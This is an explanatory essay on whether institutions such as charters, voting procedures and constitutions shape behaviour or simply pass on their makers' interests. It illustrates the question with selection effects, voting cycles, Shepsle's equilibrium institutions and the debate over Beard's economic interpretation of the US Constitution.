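# Are institutions causes of behaviour or products of their makers' interests?

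## What does it mean to ask whether an institution is a cause or a product?

An institution is a set of rules, with some means of enforcement, that governs what people may do and who decides. Constitutions, treaties, electoral systems, courts and company charters are examples. Economists and political scientists often credit institutions with large effects on how rich a country becomes or how its officials behave. But people design institutions, and they usually design ones they expect to like. So when a company with a safety board is careful, the board may be the cause, but whatever led people to set up the board could also have made the company careful without it.

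The same doubt applies to some companies that develop artificial intelligence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both have unusual legal structures meant to protect a mission other than profit. If either company behaves well, it is not obvious how much the structure contributed. Most of the vocabulary for this kind of problem comes from scholars of constitutions and treaties, who have worked on it for much longer.

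### Rules, players and company law

In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1993) defined institutions as "humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". These include formal rules such as laws, informal ones such as norms and codes of conduct, and the way people enforce both. North treated institutions as the rules of the game and organisations (firms, parties, universities) as the players. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2019), in *Prospects for institutional research*, sees a consensus forming that institutions are systems of social rules, but he counts firms among them because a firm has rules about who belongs to it and who is in charge. The two views are easy to reconcile for a company. Its charter is a set of rules, its managers and investors are players, and one can ask whether the charter changes what they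 do.

A board of directors is the group with final authority over a company's management. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* provision places a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* lists two, loyalty and care, which directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders. A nonprofit parent is an organisation without shareholders that controls a for-profit company, typically through the power to choose its directors. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in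 the charter.

The PBC illustrates why enforcement belongs in the definition of an institution. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director meets the balancing duty with any decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The people the public benefit is supposed to help have no claim of their own.

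The form still widens what directors may lawfully do. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, ruled on a financing deal at MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. The deal raised two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued because the directors had not pursued the most lucrative alternative. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), the court refused to apply to a PBC the duty to maximise stockholders' value that directors of an ordinary company can face in a sale. We can't learn from the statute whether directors use this extra freedom, or whether they would have behaved the same way in an ordinary company, so we have to look at their conduct.

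### What counts as an interest

The interests behind a rule are whatever its makers want from it, which can include seeing their values realised as well as gaining money or power. North held that formal rules serve the interests of whoever has the bargaining power to create them. Showing that a rule served its makers does not show that they were greedy. Hodgson places North among the economists who allowed for moral motives, and possibly altruism, alongside greed. A founder who fears accidents and writes a safety board into the charter is pursuing an interest just as much as an investor who demands a veto over new shares.

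Older writers often used the word "interest" more narrowly. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), contrasted interests with beliefs and thought one person with a belief had as much social power as ninety-nine with only interests. His evidence included the end of slavery in the British Empire, which he attributed to the spread of moral convictions rather than to any change in who stood to gain materially, although in the wide sense of the word the abolitionists did have an interest in abolition.

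In the wide sense, anything a person wants is an interest, so "this rule reflects its makers' interests" is close to true by definition. The claim becomes informative only when someone specifies whether the makers wanted money, power or the realisation of their values.

### Why a rule exists and what it does

Why people chose a rule is a different question from what the rule does once chosen. Suppose a landlord fits smoke alarms only to get a cheaper insurance premium. The alarms will still wake the tenants. Another landlord fits alarms out of real concern but forgets the batteries, so the alarms don't work. A third is so careful about wiring that the building would hardly ever catch fire, with or without alarms.

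Why a rule was made does not settle whether it works. Critics are mistaken to infer that a rule is a sham because it suited its makers, as are admirers who infer that it works because its makers were sincere. The origin of a rule is still useful evidence, because it suggests what else might explain the good conduct (in the third building, the wiring).

Economists and statisticians express this with the words endogenous and exogenous. A variable is endogenous if other variables in the model determine its value, and exogenous if something outside the model does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the position of the gas knob is exogenous because the cook sets it, and the flame is endogenous because it depends on the gas and the igniter. An endogenous institution is one whose form depends on the conditions or actors it is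 supposed to influence, such as a board designed by the founders it is meant to restrain. If a court assigned boards to companies by lottery, the boards would be exogenous. The resulting differences in the companies' rules would be exogenous variation, meaning differences that arose for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study.

An endogenous factor can still have an effect. In a gas grill, the flame is entirely a product of the gas and the igniter, yet it still cooks the meat. One can test this by changing the flame without touching the knob, for example by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. The encyclopedia calls this an intervention and describes it as "breaking the arrows" that point into the flame. The equivalent test for a company's board would be to add or remove the board while keeping the founders exactly as they are, and see whether the company's conduct changes.

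The whole problem fits in a diagram with three boxes, labelled interests, rule and conduct:

- An arrow from interests to rule stands for the reasons people chose the rule.
- An arrow from rule to conduct stands for the rule's effect.
- An arrow straight from interests to conduct stands for what people would do without any rule.
- An arrow from conduct back to rule stands for the influence of past behaviour on which rules people adopt or keep.

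An outside observer sees only that the rule and the conduct go together, and several combinations of these causal arrows would produce that pattern. If it arises because the conduct leads to the rule, this is reverse causation. In *The Last Instance*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski gives the example of elected governments, which survive in wealthy countries whatever their effect on economic development. Wealth and elections would then go together even if elections had never increased wealth. Similarly, a company might agree to outside inspection because it has had no accidents for years and expects the inspectors to find no problems.

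If the same interests drive both a rule and people's conduct, they are a common cause of the two. In the extreme case, called strong endogeneity, the interests behind the rule would produce the same outcome without it. Przeworski argues that such institutions have no causal power of their own.

A common cause usually shows up in data as a selection effect. Those with a rule already differed from those without it before the rule existed, and that earlier difference explains the difference in outcomes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether they enrol or not, so the programme's graduates will do well even if the classes are useless.

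### A hundred companies

An invented example shows how large a selection effect can be. Of 100 companies, 50 have cautious founders and 50 have commercial ones. Forty of the cautious companies and 10 of the commercial ones adopt an oversight board. Whether or not they have a board, 10% of the cautious companies and 30% of the commercial ones have accidents, so the boards have no effect on the accident rate.

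| | With a board | Without a board |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious founders | 40 companies, 4 accidents | 10 companies, 1 accident |
| Commercial founders | 10 companies, 3 accidents | 40 companies, 12 accidents |
| All companies | 50 companies, 7 accidents (14%) | 50 companies, 13 accidents (26%) |

Boards have no effect on accidents in this example. Cautious companies have accidents at a rate of 10% in both columns, and commercial ones at 30%. The bottom row seems to show that boards cut accidents by almost half, but the gap of 12 percentage points arises entirely because cautious companies are more likely to adopt boards. The total would stay at 20 accidents whether every company adopted a board or every company abolished its board.

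Statisticians describe this with two potential outcomes for each company: Y(1), what happens if it has a board, and Y(0), what happens if it has none. The effect of the board on that company is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average causal effect is the average of that difference over all the companies, which is zero here. As Wang and colleagues explain, each company either has a board or does not, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same company. Researchers have to compare different companies, and the comparison is fair only if they can measure whatever led some of them to adopt boards. The table lists the founders' caution, but in real life researchers mostly cannot observe it.

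Selection can make a real effect look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose boards halve the accident rate of any company that has one. With the same pattern of adoption, the accident rate would be 7% for companies with boards and 26% for the rest, so boards would look considerably more effective than they are. Now suppose instead that mostly the risky companies adopt boards, perhaps because insurers insist, so that 40 of the commercial companies and 10 of the cautious ones have them. Boards still halve accidents, but they would look almost useless, because the observed rates would be 13% with a board and 14% without.

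The naive comparison is misleading even if the founders are sincere. In the original table, cautious founders with admirable values produce the misleading gap. Evidence that a founder cares about safety is a reason to expect a safe company, but also a reason to doubt that the company's board is what makes it safe.

### Rousseau and Mill

Philosophers noticed the problem long before anyone had the statistics. In 1772 Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote about reforming Poland's constitution in *Considerations on the Government of Poland*. He insisted that institutions must suit the people who will live under them, and that only Poles, or someone who had studied Poland closely at first hand, could devise good ones for Poland. That makes institutions look like products of national character. But he also held that national institutions shape a people's character, tastes and manners, and he credited Moses,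 Lycurgus of Sparta and Numa of Rome with making nations out of very unpromising peoples. Rousseau thought the influence ran both ways, and he didn't say how to tell which direction mattered in a given case.

Mill took up this question in a chapter on how far forms of government are a matter of choice. One school of thought, he wrote, treated a constitution like a steam plough, something to design and then persuade people to use. The other treated it as a natural growth that nobody designs. He doubted that anyone fully believed either. He thought people can choose their institutions within three limits. They must be willing to accept the institution, or at least not be fiercely opposed to it. They must be willing and able to do what keeps it standing, and also what it requires of them to achieve its purpose. These limits still leave room for choice, he argued, just as people can build watermills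 even though they can't make a river run backwards.

Mill then took up a harder objection, that the strongest power in society will always end up controlling the government, so a constitution merely reflects who was already strong. He granted part of this, but replied that power has to be organised before it counts in politics, and that those who hold the government have the advantage in organising. A party that is weaker in every other respect can therefore rule for a long time simply because it is in office, though Mill thought such a government unstable, like an object balanced on its smaller end. If he was right, holding office adds to the power that people bring to it, but he did not try to estimate how much.

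## If people choose rules for their expected results, can the rules have effects of their own?

Mill could not isolate what holding office adds to a party's power. A small example from voting theory does isolate the effect of a rule, by changing the procedure while keeping the people and their wishes the same. It also raises a problem, because anyone who can see that procedures decide outcomes has a reason to fight over the procedures.

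### Three legislators and three plans

Ana, Ben and Cleo make up a legislature of three and must adopt one of three spending plans, x, y or z.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | x | y | z |
| Ben | y | z | x |
| Cleo | z | x | y |

In a three-member legislature choosing among plans x, y and z, Ana and Cleo prefer x to y, Ana and Ben prefer y to z, and Ben and Cleo prefer z to x. Whichever plan the legislature adopts, two members prefer the same alternative, so majority rule has no stable winner, which theorists call a cycle.

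The legislators could vote on two of the plans and then put the winner against the third. The result depends on which two they vote on first.

| First vote | Second vote | Plan adopted | Plan adopted if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against y (x wins) | x against z | z | y |
| y against z (y wins) | y against x | x | z |
| z against x (z wins) | z against y | y | x |

The last column allows for tactical voting, which can change the winner of the first vote. If the first vote is between x and y, Ana can see that x would then lose to z, her least favourite plan. So she votes for y, which wins and then beats z. Tactical voting changes which plan each order favours, but the order still determines which plan wins.

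Cycles are uncommon in an example this small. Three people can rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of those produce a cycle. But when a majority decides how to divide something, cycles are unavoidable. Suppose the three legislators split $100 by majority vote. Under any split, at least one of them gets some money. The other two are a majority, so they can vote to take that person's share and divide it between themselves. Cox and McCubbins (1993), in *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, summarise theorems that extend the result to policy in general. Outside rare special cases, any policy that beats the existing one can lose to another.

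### The fight moves to the rules

Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, concluded that political scientists should pay more attention to institutions. Since tastes rarely add up to a stable majority choice, they can't explain on their own what a legislature does. But he thought institutions were themselves "congealed tastes", and therefore only "unstable constants". Someone who loses under one procedure can often work out that another would have suited them better, and will then try to change the rules.

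Suppose the three legislators vote on the order of voting, and everyone votes sincerely. Ana and Cleo prefer the order that leads to x over the one that leads to y. Ana and Ben prefer the order that leads to y over the one that leads to z. Ben and Cleo prefer the order that leads to z over the one that leads to x. This is the original cycle again, with orders of voting in place of spending plans. As Cox and McCubbins put Riker's point, choice over structures "will inherit the instability of choice over policies".

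Real legislators fight over procedure in this way. *Explaining Institutional Change* (Aldrich and Shepsle, 1997) describes a 1961 vote in the US House of Representatives. The House Rules Committee could stop bills from reaching the floor, and six conservatives on the twelve-member committee seemed certain to obstruct President Kennedy's programme. Speaker Sam Rayburn proposed enlarging the committee to fifteen, and he had enough control over appointments to give his side an 8–7 majority. The House approved his proposal by 217 votes to 212.

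Members fought over the size of the committee because they expected a committee of fifteen to let through bills that a committee of twelve would block. The new rule reflected the policy interests of those who had the votes. But the fight is also a reason to think the rule mattered, because members would probably not have fought over a rule that made no difference.

### Why chosen rules can last

A procedure can also stop a cycle. Suppose x is the existing plan and Ana chairs a committee with a veto over any change. Ben and Cleo would rather have z, but Ana never lets z come to a vote, so x stays. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, who studied the committees of the US Congress, called this a structure-induced equilibrium. The existing plan survives because no alternative the rules allow has the support of everyone whose agreement the rules require. If Ben held the veto instead, the legislature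 would end up with y.

Riker's objection also applies to the veto. Ben and Cleo are a majority, so why don't they abolish it? Shepsle (2007) deals with this in *Estudiando las instituciones*, the Spanish version of a 1989 article, by distinguishing two ideas. An institutional equilibrium is the stable outcome that a given set of rules produces, such as plan x under Ana's veto. An equilibrium institution is a set of rules that survives because nobody with the power to change it wants to. Shepsle's earlier work had explained how rules make outcomes stable, but it took the rules as given and did not explain why they last.

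Uncertainty is one reason people may keep an existing rule. If each legislator gets 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, Cleo gets 1 point under Ana's veto. If she helps Ben abolish it, the two of them can adopt z, which is worth 2 points to her. But Ana and Ben could then replace z with y, which is worth 0. If she thinks all three plans are equally likely once the veto has gone, she can expect (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1 point, the same as she has now. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she will therefore side with Ana and keep a veto that only Ana can use. Cox and McCubbins credit Shepsle with the general argument that cautious people tend to keep existing rules because they know roughly what those rules produce and can only guess about untried ones.

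Ana's veto remains in place here only because of what the legislators want and expect, so it is about as endogenous as a rule can be. It still protects x, because Ben and Cleo would vote for z if they could.

Cox and McCubbins consider other reasons why rules might last. One is that putting together a new majority may take more effort than the new rule is worth. They report a common complaint that this explanation fits any outcome, since one can say that changing a rule was too hard if it survives and easy enough if it falls. Their own explanation relies on political parties. The Democratic caucus in the House required its members to support it in votes on the Speaker and on committee places, and Cox and McCubbins interpret its rules as threatening to expel members who defied it on such matters. An expelled member would lose seniority and quite possibly the next election.

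One could object that the caucus chose its own rules too, so the same problem applies to them. Cox and McCubbins partly answer this objection by arguing that some of the penalty for defecting comes from outside the legislature. Voters are attached to party labels, and a rival majority can't promise defectors that it will abolish that attachment.

Rules can still change. Shepsle considered a standard under which no group able to change a rule would ever want to, whatever happened after its adoption, and he thought virtually no institution could meet it. Makers may try to get closer to this standard by making a rule hard to change. But even a rule that lasts only ten years can affect what people do during that time.

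### Are institutions anything more than behaviour?

Shepsle began with rules and worked out how people would act under them, while the economist Andrew Schotter and the political scientist Randall Calvert began with people and treated the rules as part of how they behave. Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, quotes Calvert as writing that there is "no separate animal that we can identify as an institution", and explains the view with baseball games from his own childhood. When a ball rolled into the creek beside the field, the runner could advance one extra base. But the child who had brought the bat and ball might prefer to call it a home run, and could get his way by threatening to take them home. On this view, an institution is just the way of playing that nearly everyone will go along with, given what they expect from everyone else.

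If institutions are patterns of behaviour, it seems odd to credit them with effects, since a pattern of behaviour can't very well cause that same behaviour. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017) makes a related point about constraints, that a rule is superfluous if people would find it worthwhile to act as it requires anyway.

Whether a rule people want to follow is superfluous depends on why they want to follow it. Motorists in Britain keep left because they expect other motorists to, and motorists in France, who are just as keen to avoid a crash, keep right for the same reason. Their interest in avoiding a crash doesn't settle which side to drive on, but a rule can settle it by giving everyone the same expectation. *Constitutional stability* develops a suggestion by the political theorist Russell Hardin that constitutions work in much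 this way, as coordinating devices rather than contracts. Such a rule affects behaviour, since the same people with the same interest in staying alive would have acted differently under the opposite rule. The effect is easy to miss because the rule needs little enforcement once people expect each other to follow it. A law against driving into lakes, by contrast, would be superfluous, since people would avoid lakes whatever they expected of each other.

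Treating institutions as equilibria also helps explain why a rule can collapse overnight. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, describes how minorities in the US House once blocked business by sitting silently while the clerk called the roll, so that too few members counted as present for the House to act. On 30 January 1890, the vote on one motion was 161 to 2, with 165 Democrats in the room but silent. Speaker Thomas Reed ordered the doors locked, told the clerk to count the silent members as present, and carried on. No House rule allowed this, but a majority of those voting backed him, and two weeks later the House wrote the practice into its rules.

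The old way of counting had restrained the majority only as long as the majority tolerated it, but it had a real effect while it lasted. Aldrich and Shepsle note that minorities had used the silent roll call to extract concessions.

An institution's effects can also make it less fragile over time. The economist Greif and the political scientist Laitin argue that the study of institutions as equilibria needs to allow for this reinforcement. For example, a legislature that rewards long service tends to fill with long-serving members who want to keep the rewards.

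### When a rule only passes on its makers' interests

Przeworski (2004) is more sceptical. In *Institutions Matter?*, he points out that scholars of institutions believe both that institutions shape outcomes and that the conditions in which institutions arise shape the institutions. He argues that if those conditions shape institutions strongly enough, the institutions have no effects of their own. For example, if institutions can survive only by keeping powerful people in power, they "only transmit" the effects of the conditions that produced them, as he wrote in the earlier paper on economic development.

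In that paper, Przeworski imagines a basketball game between a team of seven-foot players and a team of players barely over five feet. The rules treat both teams equally and the referee is impartial, but everyone knows the tall team will win. Someone could propose lowering one of the baskets to make the game more even, but if the tall players decide the rules, they won't agree to it.

The example proves less than he wanted. The tall players have a reason to refuse a lower basket only if it might make them lose some games. In that case, the height of the basket affects who wins, even though the likely winners chose it. A rule can have an effect by transmitting one, as the flame does in the gas grill.

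The example of the three legislators shows how the two situations differ. Suppose Ben sets the order of voting and everyone votes sincerely. He wants y, so he puts z against x first, and y wins. If Cleo then swaps her second and third choices, so that she ranks z first, y second and x last, y now beats each of the other plans in a straight vote.

| First vote | Plan adopted with Cleo's original ranking | Plan adopted after Cleo's swap |
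|---|---|---|
| z against x (Ben's choice) | y | y |
| x against y | z | y |
| y against z | x | y |

With Cleo's original ranking, Ben's interest in getting the plan he wants entirely determines the order of voting. The order is still a cause of the result, because any other order would have produced a different plan. After the swap, the order has no effect on the result, because y wins under any order. An observer who knew only which plan Ben wanted, which order he set and which plan won could not tell the two cases apart.

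Przeworski is right that a rule has no effect of its own under strong endogeneity, where the same outcome would follow without it. But manyρules chosen for their results don't meet that much narrower condition. In the voting example, the order of votes affects the outcome when majority preferences run in a circle, but not when one plan can beat all the others. Riker used his finding that stable majorities are rare to explain why institutions are unstable, but it is also a reason to expect that many chosen procedures affect outcomes.

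People who lose a useful rule don't just give up. If Ben lost control of the order, he might win Cleo's vote for y by promising her a road in her district. If he could always do something like that just as easily, the order would make no difference to the result, even though it was how he got the result on the day. A proper test has to compare the rule with whatever its makers would have done without it. Their next-best method will often take more effort or fail more often, and the rule's contribution is the difference. Rayburn went to a great deal of trouble for a five-vote win, which suggests that he had no easy alternative.

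Przeworski's worry about evidence is harder to answer. Even if institutions have effects, researchers may be unable to detect them when different institutions exist only under different conditions. In *Institutions Matter?* he considers the possibility that democracies collapse in economic crises while dictatorships survive them. Most of the bad years would then occur under dictatorships, and democracy would look good for the economy even if it made no difference. Przeworski recommends trying different assumptions about the missing comparisons. Results that agree are at least robust to those assumptions, but if they differ, he sees nothing to do except "throw our hands up in the air".

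### When makers can't foresee the results

So far Ben and the tall basketball players have known exactly what each rule would do for them, but real designers usually don't. Shvetsova (2003), in *Endogenous Selection of Institutions and Their Exogenous Effects*, argues that makers can secure the effects they want only if they have complete information, that is, if they know everything relevant to how the rule will work, including what the other players are like. Without it, the rule they choose may have effects they didn't choose.

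Her explanation is that a rule interacts with its circumstances instead of adding a fixed amount to the outcome. Suppose a governing party passes a law that gives 20 extra seats to whichever party wins the most votes. A party with complete information would pass this law only if it was going to come first, and the seats would go where it intended. Suppose instead that the party thinks it has a 70% chance of coming first and that only one rival could beat it. The law gives it an expected advantage over the rival of (0.7 × 20) − (0.3 × 20) = 8 seats, so it has a reason to pass the law. But the rival has a 30% chance of getting the 20 seats. If it does, we can't say that the governing party's interest in power would have produced the same result without the law, because the governing party wanted the opposite.

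Muthoo and Shepsle lay out the same sequence as a timeline. People design a rule while much is still uncertain, the uncertainty then clears up, and the rule applies to whatever situation has arisen. They then decide whether to follow, revise or break it. A rule that was sensible when they adopted it may turn out quite wrong for the situation that follows.

Shvetsova's evidence is the election laws of post-communist Europe. Politicians there designed the laws and put them into practice very soon afterwards, yet in that short time the main players substantially changed their minds about which rules they wanted. This fits the idea that they had designed the laws without knowing how they would turn out. It doesn't show how much the laws affected who won, and the players could also have changed their minds because their parties' fortunes had changed.

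A rule's unforeseen effects can last much longer than the problem it was meant to solve. When Henry Clay became Speaker of the US House in 1811, it had ten standing committees, which according to Aldrich and Shepsle handled somewhat less than half of its business. By 1825 it had 26, and they received nearly 90% of all bills. Shepsle suspects that Clay was mainly interested in his own power. His coalition had split into factions after the War of 1812, and he could hold it together by giving each faction an area of policy to control. The committees later strengthened Congress in its struggles with the president, and Shepsle thinks Clay could hardly have anticipated their lasting effects, let alone wanted them. Clay's motives are inferred, but if Shepsle is right about them, they don't explain the committees' most important effect.

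One of Przeworski's own examples supports Shvetsova better than it supports him. Reformers often try to free judges from political control. He argues that where judges have low salaries, this may just make bribery cheaper, because anyone can bribe an independent judge directly, while politicians who control the courts take a share of the bribes. He meant this as a warning that institutions don't transplant well, and it is a good one. But a reform that makes bribery cheaper still has an effect, even if it isn't the one the reformers hoped for.

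Selection is still a problem when people predict a rule's effects badly. Cautious founders may be completely wrong about how an oversight board will work and still be more likely than commercially minded ones to set one up, so a board can have unforeseen effects even though its adoption is not exogenous.

Even when makers learn that a rule was a mistake, its effects can make it harder to repeal. The governing party that gave its rival 20 extra seats will presumably want to repeal the law, but the rival will by then have 20 more votes to block it.

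## Did the framers of the US Constitution vote for their own economic interests?

People may expect to profit from a rule even if they can't foresee all its effects. Scholars have argued for more than a century about whether the framers of the US Constitution expected to profit from it, and whether that expectation swayed their votes. In this dispute, "interests" usually means money, though it can also include power.

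Fifty-five delegates from twelve of the thirteen states met in Philadelphia in the summer of 1787. Under the Articles of Confederation, the national government could not tax. It had to ask the states for money through requisitions, which they often paid late or not at all. It had borrowed heavily to fight the War of Independence, and investors doubted that it would repay them, so its bonds (public securities) traded far below face value. The delegates designed a stronger government that could tax, regulate trade and pay its debts. A convention in each state then voted on whether to ratify the Constitution as a whole.

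### Beard and the bondholders

In 1913 the historian Charles Beard argued in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* that the new government was largely the work of people who stood to gain from it. He distinguished "realty" (land) from "personalty", which included bonds, money out on loan and trading stock. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Charles A. Beard, An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution* quotes his list of those who had suffered under the Articles of Confederation: holders of public securities, shippers and manufacturers, and lenders, "in short, capital as opposed to land". Beard thought the opposition came mainly from small farmers and debtors, who had reason to favour state governments that printed paper money and treated debtors leniently.

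The bonds were Beard's most striking evidence. Someone who had bought them cheaply would make a large profit if a government with the power to tax started paying them in full. As Commonplace's *Lionizing the Beard* recounts, the centre of the book is a 78-page chapter that sets out each delegate's economic interests. Almost all the delegates owned plenty of personalty.

If nearly every delegate owned personalty, owning it can't explain why they disagreed with each other. Robert Brown, in *Charles Beard and the Constitution* (1956), objected that the Treasury records Beard relied on dated from after the convention, so they didn't prove that a delegate owned bonds when he voted. Forrest McDonald, in *We the People* (1958), drew up new economic profiles of the delegates and compared them with their votes on sixteen questions at Philadelphia. He found no measurable relationship between particular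 interests and votes, and most historians came to regard Beard's thesis as refuted.

### Reconstructing the votes

The economists McGuire and Ohsfeldt (1984), in *Economic Interests and the American Constitution*, reopened the question with statistical methods that McDonald had not used. In a more detailed article on the Philadelphia votes, *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues* (1986), they point out that McDonald thought economic interests were too complicated to sort into Beard's two camps, but never claimed they had no influence.

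The convention recorded how each state voted, but not how each delegate voted. Historians have to work out individual votes from speeches, diaries, attendance records and the state totals. For example, if a state with three delegates voted yes, and one of them had spoken against the motion, the other two must have voted for it. McGuire and Ohsfeldt used McDonald's sixteen votes and had information on at most 53 delegates. Some delegates had gone home before a vote took place, so the economists did their analysis both with and without estimates of how those men would have voted.

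For each vote they estimated a logit model, which gives the probability P that a delegate voted yes:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the delegate or the people he represented, such as whether he owned slaves, whether he owned public securities, or how far he lived from navigable water, which was a proxy for how much a place depended on trade. Each b measures how strongly that fact goes with a yes vote when the other facts stay the same. If b for owning slaves were −1 (an invented figure), owning slaves would lower an otherwise identical delegate's chance of voting yes from 50% to 27%, but only from 90% to 77%. So an interest can matter a good deal for waverers and hardly at all for people with other strong reasons to vote one way.

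In the 1984 article, McGuire and Ohsfeldt reported significant patterns related to economic interests, and the two sides broadly matched Beard's description. Slaveholding was an important exception. Beard had thought slaveowners might fear a national government that could interfere with slavery or pass shipping laws to suit the North, but he expected their financial interests and their wish for protection against slave revolts to outweigh that fear. McGuire and Ohsfeldt found that, with other economic interests held constant, slaveowners opposed the Constitution. In the 1986 article, they found the same tendency in individual votes at Philadelphia, where delegates who owned slaves, or whose constituents did, were more likely to oppose measures that favoured a national form of government.

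Several historians had concluded that slaveholders were on the national side, and both findings could be true. In a hypothetical group of 60 delegates, 20 of the 30 slaveowners hold bonds, as do 10 of the 30 others.

| | Own bonds | Own no bonds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own slaves | 16 of 20 vote yes (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Own no slaves | 9 of 10 vote yes (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |

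In this example, slaveowners vote yes more often overall, but only because more of them own bonds. Among delegates with the same bondholdings, slaveowners are 10 percentage points less likely to vote yes than non-slaveowners.

McGuire's *To Form a More Perfect Union* (2003) extended the work to the thirteen ratifying conventions. Those votes are easier to interpret, because each delegate faced a single choice for or against the whole document and had less to gain from voting tactically. The economist Russell Sobel, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, identifies three factors associated with how the framers acted: their holdings of debt, their ownership of slaves, and how commercial their home districts were. McGuire found, as Beard would have expected, that delegates from remote, less commercial areas were less inclined to ratify. He claimed only that personal interests mattered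 "at the margin", alongside political philosophy and much else, and he found that they were more closely tied to particular clauses than to the overall design.

### Which findings survived rechecking

The method has serious difficulties, most of which McGuire and Ohsfeldt acknowledged. A planter from a district full of planters might vote for his own interests or for his constituents', and it is hard to separate the two using the figures. Political philosophy may also be correlated with economic interest, which creates the same problem. Delegates also traded votes, so a man could vote against his own wishes on one question in return for help on another. Every result also depended on a list of sixteen votes that McDonald had drawn up.

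Heckelman and Dougherty (2007), in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, reanalysed the same sixteen votes under different assumptions. They dropped delegates who had been absent, worked out the votes again from the original documents, tried different subsets of the votes, and redefined some of the constituencies. They found that the delegates' personal interests still mattered, but that their constituents' interests mattered less than earlier work had claimed.

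None of this tested Beard's thesis on money and debt, the issues he thought most important. So the same pair inferred votes on those issues too, in *Personalty interests at the Constitutional Convention* (2010). They found little evidence for the thesis if it means that all owners of personalty voted together and supported the Constitution, but some evidence for the looser idea that personalty and landed interests affected votes at the margin.

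The evidence is weakest for public securities. In a further paper, excerpted in law professor Josh Blackman's *Analyzing the Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention* (2011), Heckelman and Dougherty placed the delegates on a single scale and looked for what explained their positions. Owning slaves or private securities, such as bank shares, helped explain them, as did political experience and how fully a delegate's state had paid its requisitions. Holding public securities made no significant difference. This doesn't rule out an effect on a particular clause about debt, but it counts against a theory that emphasized war bonds so heavily.

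The same excerpt suggests that even a marginal effect could be important, because a delegate in the middle of his state's delegation can decide how the state votes, and a state in the middle can decide the outcome. Heckelman and Dougherty estimated that the middle delegates from Georgia and South Carolina were usually pivotal. Both were slave states, so even if slaveholding influenced votes only modestly, it may have had a large effect on the Constitution's text.

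More data has complicated the answer. Dougherty and Heckelman (2016), in *Delegate Positions on All Substantive Roll Calls*, collected 5,121 individual positions on 620 motions. That is far more evidence than sixteen votes provide, but it is only about 15% of the 34,100 positions that 55 delegates could have taken, and frequent speakers left more evidence than others. Pope and Treier (2015), in *Voting for a founding*, combined individual votes with the votes of state delegations over the convention's first two months. They concluded that economic interests had a powerful effect, but that a given interest mattered only for certain subjects, whether representation, the design of national institutions or the division of power with the states.

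Economic interests did affect how some delegates voted. The evidence is strongest for slaveholding, which Beard had expected to have the opposite effect, and weak for public bonds, which were central to his book.

### Interest, passion and reason

People can have a stake in a rule without owning anything it affects. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1995) sorts the motives of constitution-makers into interest, passion and reason. Passion includes lasting prejudices and vanity as well as sudden impulses. Reason is an impartial concern for the public good or for individual rights, though it also counts as an interest in the wide sense of the word. Elster divides interest into personal interest, the interest of a group such as a state or party, and an institution's interest in giving itself a large role in the constitution.

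Elster considers personal interest a fairly marginal factor in constitution-making generally. He gives much more weight to the interests of the states at Philadelphia, where the slave states and the trading states reached a compromise and the small states held out for equal votes in the Senate. Personal and group interests can also combine, as an example in The New Republic's review of a history by the legal scholar Michael Klarman shows. Many southern delegates thought slavery immoral and bad for their states, but they profited from it themselves and knew their states would reject a constitution that seemed to threaten it.

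The states cared about power as well as money, and how strong a national government they wanted depended partly on who would be running it. The Great Compromise gave states equal votes in the Senate and seats by population in the House of Representatives. Dougherty (2024) found that southern and large states favoured a weaker national government once they could not control both chambers.

Delegates seldom argued openly from self-interest. Elster observes that groups promoting their own interests tend to argue in public as if they were defending impartial values. Even behind closed doors, John Dickinson of Delaware called it "unfair" to leave any state without a voice in the Senate, while James Madison of Virginia, the most populous state, called it "unjust" to depart from representation by population. Dickinson could appeal to the equality of states and Madison to the equality of voters,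 and each principle favoured its advocate's own state.

Not all such talk is a disguise. Elster points out that if nobody ever cared about the public interest, nobody would gain by appealing to it. He also gives examples of people acting against their interests. The French assembly elected in 1789, for instance, adopted Robespierre's proposal to bar its own members from the next legislature.

The Philadelphia delegates agreed to keep their debates private, partly so that nobody would stick to an opinion out of vanity after stating it in public. Elster thinks this made discussion more honest but also left more room for hard bargaining, since people have less need to justify their demands in private. He finds both exceptionally good arguments and exceptionally hard bargains in Madison's notes. Speakers in the French assembly, who debated in front of crowds, talked only of the public interest.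 A constitution-maker's public statements are therefore rather poor evidence of why he wanted a rule.

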